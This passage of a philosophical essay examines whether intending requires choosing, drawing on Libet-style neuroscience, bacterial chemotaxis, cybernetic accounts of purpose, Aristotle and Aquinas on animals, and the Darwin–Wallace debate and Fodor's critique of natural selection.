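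His main reply to Libet is that the early activity may not be a decision. It could reflect an urge to flex soon, a cause of such an urge, preparation of the muscles, or just imagining the movement. Some participants may treat the urge, once they feel it, as a signal to decide whether to flex right away or wait. If so, they decide when they think they do, or slightly later.

To support this, Mele asks how long a decision takes to reach the muscles. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller had people listen for a tone. In one condition, they always had to tap a key after the tone. In another, they were to wait for the tone before deciding whether to tap, and to tap about half the time. Brain activity in the second before the tone was the same whether or not people went on to tap, so it did not represent a decision to move. The muscles became active within about 150 milliseconds after the tone. If a decision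 came in between, it took less time than that to take effect, far short of the 550 milliseconds that Libet's interpretation requires.

A decision prompted by a tone may reach the muscles unusually quickly, because people are waiting for the tone with a finger on the key. But for Libet's figure to be correct, it would have to reach them several times faster than a decision made without a tone.

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can still change their minds. Participants pressed a button with a foot whenever they liked while a light was green, and lost points if they pressed after it turned red. The team trained a computer to detect each person's readiness potential and turn the light red before they pressed. The potential began about a second before the muscles moved, but people could cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before, so the early part of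 the signal did not commit them to moving. *Free will beyond confusion* observes that Libet himself took the potential to mark only the start of a process that need not end in movement.

Some later experiments appear to detect decisions much earlier than Libet did. Using a brain scanner, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues could predict which of two buttons a person would press about seven seconds before the person was aware of choosing, though with only about 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Mele suggests that they detected a slight unconscious bias towards one button. This seems right, since someone who had settled on the left button seven seconds earlier should not press the right one four times in ten. His explanation is less convincing for a 2011 experiment that used electrodes inside the brain. Fried and two colleagues predicted when a person would report the urge to press a key,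 with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the reported time. Even so, they may have predicted the decision from its causes rather than observed the decision itself.

### Drifting to a threshold

If the early activity is not a decision, much of it may be random, as Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) propose in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*. Brain activity rises and falls all the time. When an experimenter tells people to move at some point but gives them no reason to pick one moment over another, a chance fluctuation can determine when they move.

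Their model is a leaky accumulator. Let *x* be the level of activity. In each short interval Δ*t*, it changes by

(*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + *cξ* √Δ*t*

Here *I* is a steady push from the instruction to move sooner or later, and *kx* is a leak, which pulls the activity down more strongly the higher it gets. The last term is noise, where *ξ* is a new random number each time and *c* sets the size of the fluctuations. When *x* reaches a threshold, a movement follows. Because the push is weak, *x* mostly wanders below the threshold until a fluctuation carries it over.

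Random wandering can produce a smooth rise because researchers average only the stretches that end in a movement. Suppose someone averages the water level in the days before every flood on a river over a century. The average will climb steadily towards the flood, even if the rain was random and nothing on the first of those days made a flood inevitable. It leaves out the many other occasions when the river rose and then fell again. Brain activity also often rises without a movement, and Libet's method left out those rises.

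On this model, the brain decides only when the activity reaches the threshold, not when the readiness potential starts. Schurger and colleagues place that moment within the last 200 milliseconds or so before the muscles move. Libet's participants said they felt the urge at close to the same time, and they may have reported no earlier decision because they hadn't made one.

Schurger and colleagues also tested a prediction of the model by interrupting people with a click that meant they should press the button immediately. The clicks came at random, so nobody could prepare for them, but responses should be faster when activity happened to be high already, because it had less far to rise before a press. The fastest third of responses did follow a slow build-up that had begun well before the click. To exclude trials where people had been about to press anyway, the experimenters asked them to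 say "coincidence", which they did on only 4% of trials.

Not all of the activity before a movement seems to be noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target in a perceptual task and let them skip ahead whenever they liked. In other blocks, they skipped when instructed. Brain activity became more similar across trials before people skipped of their own accord, which suggests some consistent preparation. Schurger co-wrote both papers, so the result is better read as an addition to the model than as an attack on it.

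Recent work has not settled what the readiness potential is. *Probing for intentions* finds that its early part does not reflect people's awareness of preparing to move, so it does not mark the start of a conscious intention. This is a problem for identifying the early signal with a felt urge, one of the possibilities Mele lists, along with causes of an urge and unconscious preparation. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied actions carried out through a brain–machine interface and found that neurons in the primary motor cortex responded at about the time of the felt intention. That area is the last stage in the cortex before a command goes to the muscles. If this holds more widely, the feeling may belong to a late stage of the process rather than the beginning of the build-up.

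### A thousand dollars for charity

The timing of a wrist movement is trivial, like the shopper's pick from a row of identical tins. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the readiness potential also comes before choices people care about. They showed participants the names of two charities and asked them to press a left or right key. In some blocks, the participant chose which charity would get $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The screens and hand movements were the same, so any difference in the readiness potential had to come from whether the choice affected the donations.

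The 18 people in the analysis took the consequential choices seriously. They took about 2.3 seconds on average to make them, compared with 1 second for the arbitrary ones, and took longer when they had earlier rated the two charities similarly. Their choices matched those ratings 91% of the time when the money was at stake and 52% of the time, close to chance, when it was not.

The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices, but it was absent or at least much weaker before the choices that mattered. Fourteen of the 18 participants showed a clear build-up in the last second before arbitrary choices, and only five did before the choices that mattered. A different signal, which reflects the motor cortex preparing one hand or the other, was the same in both conditions. So the participants did prepare to move when the money was at stake, but without the slow build-up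 that Libet had relied on.

Maoz and colleagues explain this by adding a second process to Schurger's model, which compares the value of the options. In an easy choice that mattered, the push towards the charity the person preferred was nearly four times as strong as the push towards the other (0.23 against 0.06). In an easy arbitrary choice, the two pushes were almost equal (0.24 and 0.21) and the noise was much larger (0.22, compared with 0.08 in the choice that mattered). These numbers come from fitting the model to people's choices and response times, and the researchers do not claim that only this model would fit.

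One of the statistical tests was inconclusive about whether the readiness potential was absent or just weak when the money mattered. The participants also responded as soon as they had decided, with no clock to watch, so we can't tell from the experiment when they became aware of deciding. The experiment also doesn't show that conscious thought caused the choices that mattered. Maoz and colleagues expect that other brain activity came before those choices, because otherwise the decisions would have no basis in the brain.

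### Whether anyone decided

Libet's experiment can be read as showing that people intend to flex their wrists without deciding to. *The performance of mind* objects that the participants had already consciously decided to move when they took on the task, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. This is a fair point, but it isn't enough to support the claim that intending requires deciding. Like the man who has a policy of keeping his office locked, a participant who has agreed to flex now and then still needs an intention to flex at this moment.

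Schurger's model describes how that intention might arise, but not whether the person decides. In the model, "decision" means that activity reaches a threshold, which can happen in a person who is making up her mind or in one who finds herself moving. Mele, who silently said "now!", seems to have decided when to flex each time. Someone who relaxed and let her hand move when she felt like it probably acquired an intention without actively forming it. The brain recordings might look the same in both cases. So the experiments make it easier to understand how someone could have an intention without making a decision, but the evidence that this happens still comes mostly from ordinary cases such as unlocking a door.

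The argument that nobody chooses is weaker. It depends on Libet's early signal being a completed decision, but the people in Schultze-Kraft's experiment could still stop long after the signal had begun. It also depends on findings about wrist movements applying to other choices. László Bernáth, in the volume by Feltz and colleagues, explains that experimenters use such trivial choices because people with reasons to prefer one option might act on an intention they had consciously formed earlier, which the experimenter could not rule out. But this precaution also removes most of what people do when they choose something important. Because participants are told not to plan, and therefore not to think, it is unsurprising that conscious thinking plays little part in when they move.

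Even if someone did find brain activity that reliably came before every important decision, this would not by itself show that the person had made no decision, because the activity might be her deliberation, or part of it. If the activity fixed the outcome in advance, it would raise the same question as determinism, which is whether she could have chosen otherwise. Someone who compares two charities for two and a half seconds, then gives $1,000 to the one she had rated higher, has settled on one of two options for a reason, regardless of what her neurons were doing during that time.

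## A bacterium swimming towards food: pursuing an end without deliberating

Like the people who chose between two charities, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes a comparison. Its comparison covers a few seconds, and its next movement depends on the result. It tends to end up where there is more food, though it has no brain to think with. If it intends to reach the food but cannot choose anything, then the capacity claim, that only a being able to choose can have intentions, is false.

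### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long, thin filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curving path, which biologists call a run. When some turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles in place, then starts a new run in a roughly random direction. In *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a paper on how bacteria move in response to chemicals, the biophysicist Howard Berg (1988) says that runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles about 0.1 seconds. A later study, *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, followed 2,551 cells of the same strain and found typical times of 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 seconds for tumbles.

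The lengths of the runs are random too. In the lectures *Cellular Motility*, Lecuit reprints a page from the 1972 paper in which Berg and a colleague first tracked single cells. They found that in uniform surroundings the chance of a run ending in the next instant is the same however long the run has lasted. Runs last one second on average, so the chance that one lasts longer than *t* seconds is *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, or about one in twenty for three seconds.

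When an attractive chemical is more concentrated in one direction, runs that happen to go up the gradient last longer, while runs down it stay about the same length. This difference is enough to make the cell drift up the gradient, although it never turns towards the food.

The cell can't find the gradient by comparing its front with its back. Because it is moving, it always absorbs more molecules in front, so every direction would seem favourable. It compares the present with the recent past instead. Let *c*(*t* − *s*) be the concentration *s* seconds ago. The tendency to keep running changes in proportion to

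∫₀⁴ *w*(*s*) *c*(*t* − *s*) d*s*

where the weight *w* is positive for the last second and negative for the three seconds before it. The positive and negative parts cancel out, so a steady concentration has no effect, however high it is. For a rough illustration, give the last second a weight of 3 and each of the earlier seconds a weight of −1. If the concentration rises from 10 to 11, 12 and 13, the sum is 39 − 33 = 6, and the run will probably go on for longer. If it stays at 13, the sum is 0. When the sum is negative, the cell mostly ignores it, which is why Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist".

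The mechanism is very sensitive. A cell has roughly 600 receptors for the attractant aspartate, and when one more of them binds a molecule, the fraction of time the filaments turn anticlockwise briefly rises by about 0.1. Progress is still slow, and Berg reports a simulation in which cells drifted up a gradient at about 8% of their swimming speed.

An experiment from 1974 shows how little information the cell uses. The researchers used an enzyme to produce an attractant evenly throughout the liquid, so the concentration rose everywhere and no direction was better than any other. Runs in every direction became longer.

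### Is any of this choosing or intending?

Berg writes that a running cell "decides" whether to tumble. *How bacteria swim*, his later short account in Atlas of Science, describes a cell on a favourable run as postponing the choice of a new direction. In the simulation, the decision is a random draw whose odds depend on the last four seconds. The cell may run on or tumble, but a radioactive atom also may or may not decay. Nor does the cell choose its direction. It swims whichever way a tumble leaves it pointing, for a longer or shorter time.

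Biologists can analyse a cell's response to a mixture of an attractant and a repellent as the response to a single stimulus of equivalent strength, so there is no need to suppose that the cell considers the two separately or decides between them.

It is also hard to find an intention in the bacterium. The cell compares concentrations over only four seconds, and it detects a rise in concentration, not the food causing it. If the food disappears, the cell goes back to runs of ordinary length. The jumping spider *Portia*, by contrast, went on pursuing its prey for about an hour while the prey was out of sight, so something seems to have kept it to its goal. The bacterium is goal-directed, since it corrects its course when knocked off it, but it hasn't settled on anything and has no plans for an intention to guide.

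If this is right, the bacterium neither chooses nor intends. That is consistent with the capacity claim but hardly supports it, because a stone doesn't choose or intend either. The bacterium would count against the claim only if intending required less than being settled on something. Several philosophers and scientists have thought that intending does require less, or that having a purpose does.

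### A thermostat and a torpedo

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between the actual state and the required one and acts to reduce it. Such devices are old, and by 1624 the inventor Cornelis Drebbel had a reputation for a furnace that would keep its fire at any desired heat.

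During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They failed, but *The Birth of Cybernetics* explains that the project led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. He and Bigelow published this idea in 1943 with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, they concluded that negative feedback controls purposeful behaviour, and that what matters in such a system, whether organism or machine, is the information that travels round a closed path.

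"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that some machines, but not all, have purposes. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final state. A torpedo that senses its target and steers towards it does have such a state, and the paper calls it intrinsically purposeful. On this view, a thermostat and a bacterium can both have purposes without choosing anything.

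In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called the essay "highly original and provocative" and then attacked it. Among other things, he criticised its talk of a "final condition" and of a "correlation" between the behaving thing and another object. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that there was little in the essay "to which he does not emphatically object".

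The feedback account has trouble explaining a search for something that isn't there. A man who searches a dark kitchen for matches he used up last week is acting with a purpose, but there are no matches for him to reach or be correlated with. A defender of the account could say that the man compares what he touches with what he is looking for. But then the account relies on a state of mind that is about matches, and we can't explain his purpose by his behaviour and surroundings alone.

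In a later rejoinder, Taylor also remarked that a person does not have to observe his own behaviour to find out his purpose. This seems to be a serious difficulty for the view that a purpose is only a pattern in behaviour, since on that view he would have to learn his purpose the way other people do, by observing his behaviour.

Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man down a road in order to run him over, and asked what important difference it would make whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls was steering. It may make no important difference for predicting where the car will go, but a human driver could tell us why he was following the man, and a court would want to know whether he had decided to run him over.

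### An end of its own

Even if feedback is not enough for a purpose of the human kind, the bacterium seems to differ from the thermostat in that it benefits from what it does. *E. coli* builds its filaments and receptors out of what it takes in, and without food it would eventually stop swimming and die. When a thermostat fails, the people in the house get cold, but the thermostat is no worse off. Memory does not distinguish the two, since an engineer could easily build a heating control that responds to how fast the temperature is changing.

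Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues based a definition of agency on this idea in 2009. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they define a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. To do something, it must regulate its own exchanges with its surroundings, and it must also maintain itself through its metabolism. Bacteria meet these conditions, and their most basic goal is to go on existing. They don't need to mentally represent this goal or anything else. Thermostats do not qualify, and the three thought existing robots didn't either.

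Minimal agency does not contradict the capacity claim, because a minimal agent need not have any intentions. The Encyclopedia notes that the standard theory of action can accept minimal agency as a more basic kind than intentional agency.

Experiments by Julius Adler make it less clear what the bacterium's goal is. In a 1969 article, which Lecuit reprints in part, Adler put a thin tube containing a chemical into a drop of bacteria and counted how many swam into it in an hour. A tube of glucose attracted up to about 187,000. Glycerol attracted none, though *E. coli* can live on it. Mutants that could not use the sugar galactose still swam strongly towards it. So the cells respond to particular chemicals, whether or not those chemicals benefit them.

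A mutant swimming towards galactose regulates its movements, but those movements do nothing to keep it alive. Barandiaran and his colleagues could reply that the cell maintains itself in other ways, and that swimming up a gradient normally helps it do so. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the goal of the swimming depend not only on what the cell is doing now but also on what usually happened to its ancestors, among which natural selection produced the mechanism.

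Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis in genetics, sets a higher standard for agency. By his definition, an agent must be able to choose what to do, and control what it does, in light of its own aims or reasons. He also thinks agency comes in degrees. For example, someone who steals bread for fun has more control than someone who steals it to feed their family, and a person's control can increase as they recover from an addiction.

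Potter uses evidence from thermodynamics and systems biology to argue that an organism can cause its own actions. He draws on neuroscience, psychology and decision theory to explain how an agent can have more than one action open to it and control which one it takes. This explanation is a model of deliberation, so applying it to a single cell would require a further argument. *E. coli* has more than one possible next movement, but it's doubtful that it controls which one occurs, since its surroundings affect only the odds. Potter is also cautious about how far agency extends. He argues that the evidence does not support a literal reading of some biologists' claim that developing organisms purposively control their own development.

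### The doctor, the archer and the hound

Aristotle would have accepted that a bacterium pursues an end without deliberating. He believed that swallows building nests, spiders spinning webs and plants sending their roots down for nourishment all act for the sake of something, although they don't inquire or deliberate first. He thought it absurd to deny that there is a purpose just because we see no deliberation. Crafts don't deliberate either, he said, and if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would come about by nature in the same way. He compared nature to a doctor who treats himself.

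Aristotle's argument for purposes in nature is weak. He reasoned that whatever happens always or usually is not due to chance, so it must be for an end. But rain is usual in winter, as he himself points out, and few people would now say that it falls for the sake of anything. His remark about crafts doesn't depend on this argument. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that nobody deliberates about how to write the letters of the alphabet. Someone writing a note still forms each letter for a purpose, much as Mele unlocked his office door on purpose without making up his mind to.

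Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. By choice he means a desire, resulting from deliberation, for something in our own power, and he thinks we deliberate only about means. A doctor takes healing as the end and deliberates only about how to achieve it. Similarly, we wish to be healthy, and we choose the things that will make us so. If Aristotle is right, even adults do not choose an end, at least while treating it as an end, so a doctor can aim at healing a patient without having chosen that aim.

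Carron argues that Aristotle allows children and animals a limited kind of responsibility for what they cause through their own conscious activity. On this reading, they can be praised or blamed even though they cannot choose.

Aristotle's account leaves open whether animals *intend* their ends. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas answered in *Summa Theologiae* that they do in one sense but not in another. He says that to intend is to tend towards something, and that both a mover and the thing it moves can do this. An arrow tends towards the target because the archer sends it there. Aquinas thinks that God moves nature to its ends in a similar way, and that animals intend their ends in this sense because natural instinct moves them. In the other sense, which Aquinas regards as the proper one, to intend something is to direct one's own movement, or something else's, towards an end, which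 only a being with reason can do.

Aquinas also argues that animals do not choose. Choosing means taking one thing in preference to another, so there must be several things one could take. But nature has fixed an animal's appetite on one thing. When a sheep eats one kind of grass and refuses another, he says, it no more chooses than fire does when it moves upwards instead of downwards.

Aquinas considers an ancient example that seems to show that animals choose. A hound chasing a stag reaches a three-way fork. It sniffs at the first two roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas answers that an arrow flies straight as though reason guided it, and a clock moves in an orderly way, but the reason belongs to the archer or the clockmaker. The hound's cleverness likewise comes from the one who made its nature.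 His evidence that animals don't choose is that all animals of the same nature always act in the same way.

Whether members of a species act alike is poor evidence of whether they choose. *E. coli* cells of the same strain in the same gradient follow different paths because their tumbles are random, and this gives us no reason to think that they choose. If every human being pulled a hand away from a fire after thinking about it, their acting alike would not show that none of them had chosen to.

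Whether the capacity claim is true depends on which of Aquinas's two senses of "intend" we use. In the arrow's sense, things that can't choose often intend ends, so the claim is false. But this is a weak sense of the word. If nobody aimed the bacterium at its food, as someone aimed the arrow, then saying that it intends the food means only that it tends towards it.

Aquinas says that we can intend an end before we have settled on the means, which are what we choose. A sick woman may intend to get well before she has chosen between two medicines. If nobody chooses ends, intention can then come before any choice, which is a further problem for the decision claim. But Aquinas also says that when we intend to be healthy, we want to reach health through something else. Someone who intends to get well in this sense still has to find a means and take it. If finding a means involves being able to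 choose one, only beings that can choose have intentions in the proper sense, as the capacity claim says.

### A bloodhound on the screen

Berg mentions that people who watch simulated bacteria on a computer screen get the impression of a bloodhound following a scent, though they are watching a program draw a line.

The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel produced a similar effect in 1944 with a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle. Viewers readily described the shapes as characters who fought, hid and chased one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this work as evidence of a pervasive tendency to explain what we see in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

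The film gives us a reason to distrust the impression that something intends what it does. People form this impression even when they know they are looking at cardboard or ink, so the fact that a bacterium seems to be searching for food is very weak evidence that it intends to find any. Some things do have intentions, though, just as real faces exist even though we also see faces in clouds. The viewers weren't entirely wrong about the film, either, because someone did intend the large triangle to look as if it was chasing the small one. That intention belonged to the filmmaker, much as the purpose shown in the flight of Aquinas's arrow belongs to the archer.

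In his account of the intentional stance, Dennett treats our readiness to see intentions as a useful tool. He holds that we can appropriately ascribe beliefs and desires to something when doing so lets us predict its behaviour, and that there is then no further question about whether it really has them. On this view, a bacterium could want food and believe that there is more of it ahead.

Describing *E. coli* as wanting food leads to wrong predictions in Adler's experiments. The bacterium does not swim towards glycerol, which it can use as food, and mutants swim towards a sugar that they can't use. We could predict its behaviour correctly by saying that it wants glucose, galactose, aspartate and the other attractants, and that it believes things are improving whenever the concentration of one has risen in the last few seconds, but we would only be restating the mechanism in the language of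 belief and desire. The intentional stance is much more useful with a person. If we know that she intends to take the train on Friday, we can often predict that she will be at the station without knowing anything about her brain.

Critics object that Dennett makes intention depend on the observer. Someone who knew every molecule in the woman's body could predict her movements without mentioning trains, and it would be very odd if her intention existed for her friends but not for this observer. Dennett has replied that words like "belief" and "intention" pick out real patterns, and that an observer who ignored them would be missing something. This partly answers the objection, but the Encyclopedia notes that most supporters of the standard theory of action don't think successful prediction is enough. They think a being has beliefs and intentions only if it has the right internal states, with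 the right content.

The realist view fits better with the idea that intention is a state of being settled on doing something. A woman who has told nobody about her plan to leave is settled on leaving, even if for now she behaves exactly as if she were staying.

### Whether a cat can intend to catch a bird

If bacteria do not have intentions and people do, the capacity claim should be tested on cases in between. Anscombe thought that animals have intentions but cannot express them. When we say that a cat is crouching and slinking along in order to catch a bird, we already use the concept of intention. People can express their intentions by saying what they are going to do, but the cat can't, and Anscombe didn't count its stalking as an expression of its intention.

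Davidson disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought only human beings have the attitudes that the standard theory requires, because having them requires language. Roughly, he argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs may be mistaken, and that this understanding comes only from communicating with others. If Davidson is right, no cat, spider or bacterium intends anything, so none can be a counterexample to the capacity claim.

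A one-year-old who crawls across the room, moves a cushion and picks up the ball behind it seems to have intended to get the ball, but Davidson would have to say that she didn't, or not fully. It is also unclear why she needs to understand that beliefs can be mistaken in order to have mistaken beliefs. If the ball isn't there, she looks surprised and searches somewhere else.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff take a middle position, holding that we are justified in ascribing mental states to an animal if those states best explain its behaviour. This test can be hard to apply because, as Kim Sterelny points out, we can sometimes replace an explanation in terms of desires with an equally good one in terms of drives, which may not represent anything. Hunger can make a cat restless without the cat having any bird in mind. But it is difficult to explain in terms of drives why a cat keeps low behind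 a hedge while a bird is on one side of the lawn, then creeps round when the bird hops to the other.

If Anscombe is right that the cat intends to catch the bird, whether this refutes the capacity claim depends on how much choosing requires. If it requires deliberation, as Aristotle thought, the cat probably cannot choose, and the claim is false. But deciding in Mele's sense requires only being unsettled about what to do and then forming an intention. The macaques that learned to skip a difficult trial seem to have responded to their own uncertainty, although they probably had no concept of it. A cat that looks back and forth between two birds before going after one may also have been unsettled and then decided.

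If the cat's hesitation can be explained as merely two drives competing until the stronger one won, its stalking might be explained in a similar way, and we would have less reason to believe that it intended to catch a bird. The evidence that cats have intentions comes largely from how they change their approach as the bird moves, and a cat that can go round a hedge either way seems to have at least a modest ability to choose.

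## Natural selection: selecting without a chooser

A cat's skill at stalking birds evolved by natural selection, as did a bacterium's receptors and the human heart. If the heart got its purpose this way, and nobody does the selecting, then the chooser claim, that someone chose everything that has a purpose, is false.

Before Darwin, it was hard to doubt that apparent purpose in nature required an intention. Aquinas compared nature to an arrow shot by an archer at a target. Veit (2021) recalls in *Agential thinking* that Kant thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had arranged. Darwin published such an explanation in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). But he called the process "natural selection", and people normally use "select" for something a person does.

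### The letters of July 1866

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, wrote to Darwin on 2 July 1866 that intelligent people kept misunderstanding it. He cited a recent anonymous article that accused Darwin of not seeing that natural selection needs "the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'", as a breeder's selection of animals does. He also cited a recent review, which reported that the French philosopher Paul Janet thought natural selection could achieve nothing without thought and direction. Wallace had often heard the same objection in conversation.

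Wallace thought these critics were wrong, but he blamed Darwin's language for their mistake. Darwin constantly compared natural selection with breeding and wrote about Nature as if she were a person who looked after living things. Wallace suggested using "survival of the fittest" instead, a phrase the philosopher Herbert Spencer had introduced in 1864, because it does not imply an intelligent chooser. He also thought the phrase was more accurate, because nature "does not so much select special variations, as exterminate the most unfavourable ones".

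Wallace's last point concerns a difference in process as well as wording. Someone choosing apples for a pie looks through them and takes the ones she wants. In nature, some animals starve or freeze before they can reproduce, and the traits of the others become more common without anyone having to look through the animals or want any of them.

Darwin replied three days later that Spencer's expression was excellent but awkward to use as the subject of a verb. One can write that natural selection preserves a trait, but "survival of the fittest preserves a trait" sounds odd. He still saw some advantage in a term that linked nature with the work of breeders, and he doubted that people would give up one already so widely used. He joked that this would depend on "the survival of the fittest". Wallace had also pointed out that Darwin used "natural selection" for both the preservation of favourable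 variations and the change that results, a criticism Darwin called "unanswerable".

The printers had nearly finished the next edition of the *Origin* by then. In the fifth edition, in 1869, Darwin added "survival of the fittest" to the title of the chapter on natural selection, to seven places in its text and six places elsewhere. He left unchanged a sentence in which Nature selects for the good of the being "which she tends". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, Wallace crossed out "natural selection" wherever it occurred in his own copy of the first edition and pencilled in Spencer's phrase. But people misunderstood that phrase too. In 1871 James Martineau took it to mean the survival of the better, and Spencer had to defend it.

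Darwin tried to clarify his term as early as the third edition of *On the Origin of Species*, in 1861. *The selection of the "Survival of the Fittest"* (Paul, 1988) quotes the defence he gave in later editions. Some critics had thought that "selection" meant a conscious choice by the animals that change, and had even objected that plants have no will. Darwin agreed that natural selection is literally "a false term", but pointed out that nobody objected when chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although an acid does not really elect the base it combines with. He thought that everyone understands such metaphors and that they are almost necessary for brevity.

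This answers the critics who took the word literally, but Darwin relied on his comparison with breeding more than chemists relied on the word "elective", because he wanted the breeders' results to count as evidence. If people can produce very different pigeons by breeding from some birds and not others, a similar sorting in nature might produce different species. Michael Ruse, whom Paul cites, thinks Darwin was following the astronomer John Herschel, who held that the best evidence for a cause is its similarity to one we already know.

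The comparison with breeding supports Darwin's theory only if the breeder's results come from the sorting and not from his having a result in mind. Darwin described a case like this, which he called unconscious selection. People who keep pointers try to get the best dogs they can and then breed from them. Over many generations, their choices of which dogs to keep change the breed, though nobody wanted or chose that change.

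### A five per cent advantage

Simple arithmetic shows how a trait can spread without anyone choosing it. Suppose that 1% of a large population of moths are dark, and that the dark moths leave 5% more offspring on average than pale ones because birds often fail to see the dark ones. For simplicity, suppose also that offspring always have their parents' colour and that the advantage stays the same.

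In a population of 10,000, there are 100 dark moths and 9,900 pale ones. If the pale moths just replace themselves, the next generation has 105 dark moths and 9,900 pale ones. The odds, meaning the number of dark moths divided by the number of pale ones, started at 1/99 and have grown by a factor of 1.05. The same thing happens in each generation, so after *n* generations the odds are

1.05<sup>*n*</sup> / 99

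Half the moths are dark when the odds equal 1. This happens when 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations.

| Generations | Dark moths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 188 | 99% |

Nothing compares dark moths with pale ones as options or represents a population of dark moths as a goal. Each bird may choose which moth to chase, but no bird is trying to change the population. Even a swimming bacterium does more comparing than natural selection does. The moths are like money in two savings accounts with different interest rates. The account with the higher rate will eventually hold most of the money, even if nobody compares the two.

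The process has no fixed target either, unlike a thermostat, which keeps a room near a set temperature. If the trees became paler and birds began to notice dark moths more easily, pale moths would spread in the same way.

Someone could still believe that God arranged the laws of nature so that hearts would evolve. The arithmetic does not rule this out, but it works equally well if nobody arranged anything. A defender of the chooser claim therefore can't argue, as Janet apparently did, that selection needs direction to produce anything useful.

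### Does the heart have a purpose?

The defender might instead deny that the heart has a purpose. Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths compare the heart with the sun, in an example that Veit repeats. The sun warms the Earth and makes life possible, but that is not what it is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and people readily say it is for pumping, not thumping.

Many philosophers of biology use natural selection to explain why the heart has a purpose and the sun does not. On their view, the heart's purpose is the effect it was selected for. Hearts are common now because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. No earlier suns left more offspring because they warmed planets, so the sun has no purpose of this kind. Whether an organ's purpose in this sense is also the animal's own is a separate question.

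Alex Rosenberg argues that physics leaves no room for purposes in nature, or even in human thought. If he is right, the claim that every purpose requires a chooser has no counterexamples, but only because nothing has a purpose, including keys. Someone who believed the claim because keys have purposes and locksmiths choose their shapes would lose that reason for believing it. Daniel Dennett argues instead that the living world is full of purposes and that Darwin explained how they can exist without a designer.

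If purposes come from past selection and there really was selection for pumping, the chooser claim is false. But every heart that pumped also thumped, so the animals that survived had hearts that did both. We therefore need a reason to say that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping.

### Flies and black dots

In *Against Darwinism*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we shouldn't say it about either. He and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later expanded the attack into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*. In *It Got Eaten*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, Peter Godfrey-Smith compared Fodor's ambition with Noam Chomsky's critique of behaviourism, which damaged a scientific programme by examining its basic ideas, without new experiments.

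Fodor distinguishes selecting things from selecting for a trait. If someone takes all the flies out of a jar, and the flies are the only black things in it, she has also taken out all the black things, but it doesn't follow that she took them because they were black.

1. Two traits may always occur together.
2. If they do, every survivor with one trait also has the other, so the facts about which organisms survived don't show which trait the selection was for.
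3. A breeder can nevertheless select for just one of the traits, because he has it in mind.
4. Nature has no mind.
5. General laws about which traits win could also decide the matter, but there are probably no such laws.
6. So there is no fact about which trait natural selection was for.

Fodor illustrates the third step with Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. Granny may not know this, and she is selecting for what the flowers will earn, not for their roots. If the plants that sold well did not have elaborate roots, she would still keep them. As *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* puts his point, we can find out which trait a breeder was selecting for by asking him.

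Fodor's main example from nature is a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, most of the small black dots in the air are flies, so a frog that snaps at black dots catches as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies. Was there selection for snapping at flies or for snapping at black dots? Fodor thinks the answer depends on what would have happened if most of the dots had been pellets. A breeder who wanted frogs to catch flies would then have kept only the frogs that ignored pellets. But no one was breeding these frogs, so we can't answer the question by appealing to what anyone wanted.

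The argument needs its fifth step because a law could replace the breeder. If it were a law that fly-snappers beat dot-snappers, we could also use it to predict what would happen in a world full of pellets. Fodor doubts that there are laws of this kind, because whether a trait helps depends heavily on circumstances. Being green may hide an animal in green surroundings, but camouflage can also make it harder to find a mate. Being large makes it harder to hide, and being small is dangerous if the predators are large.

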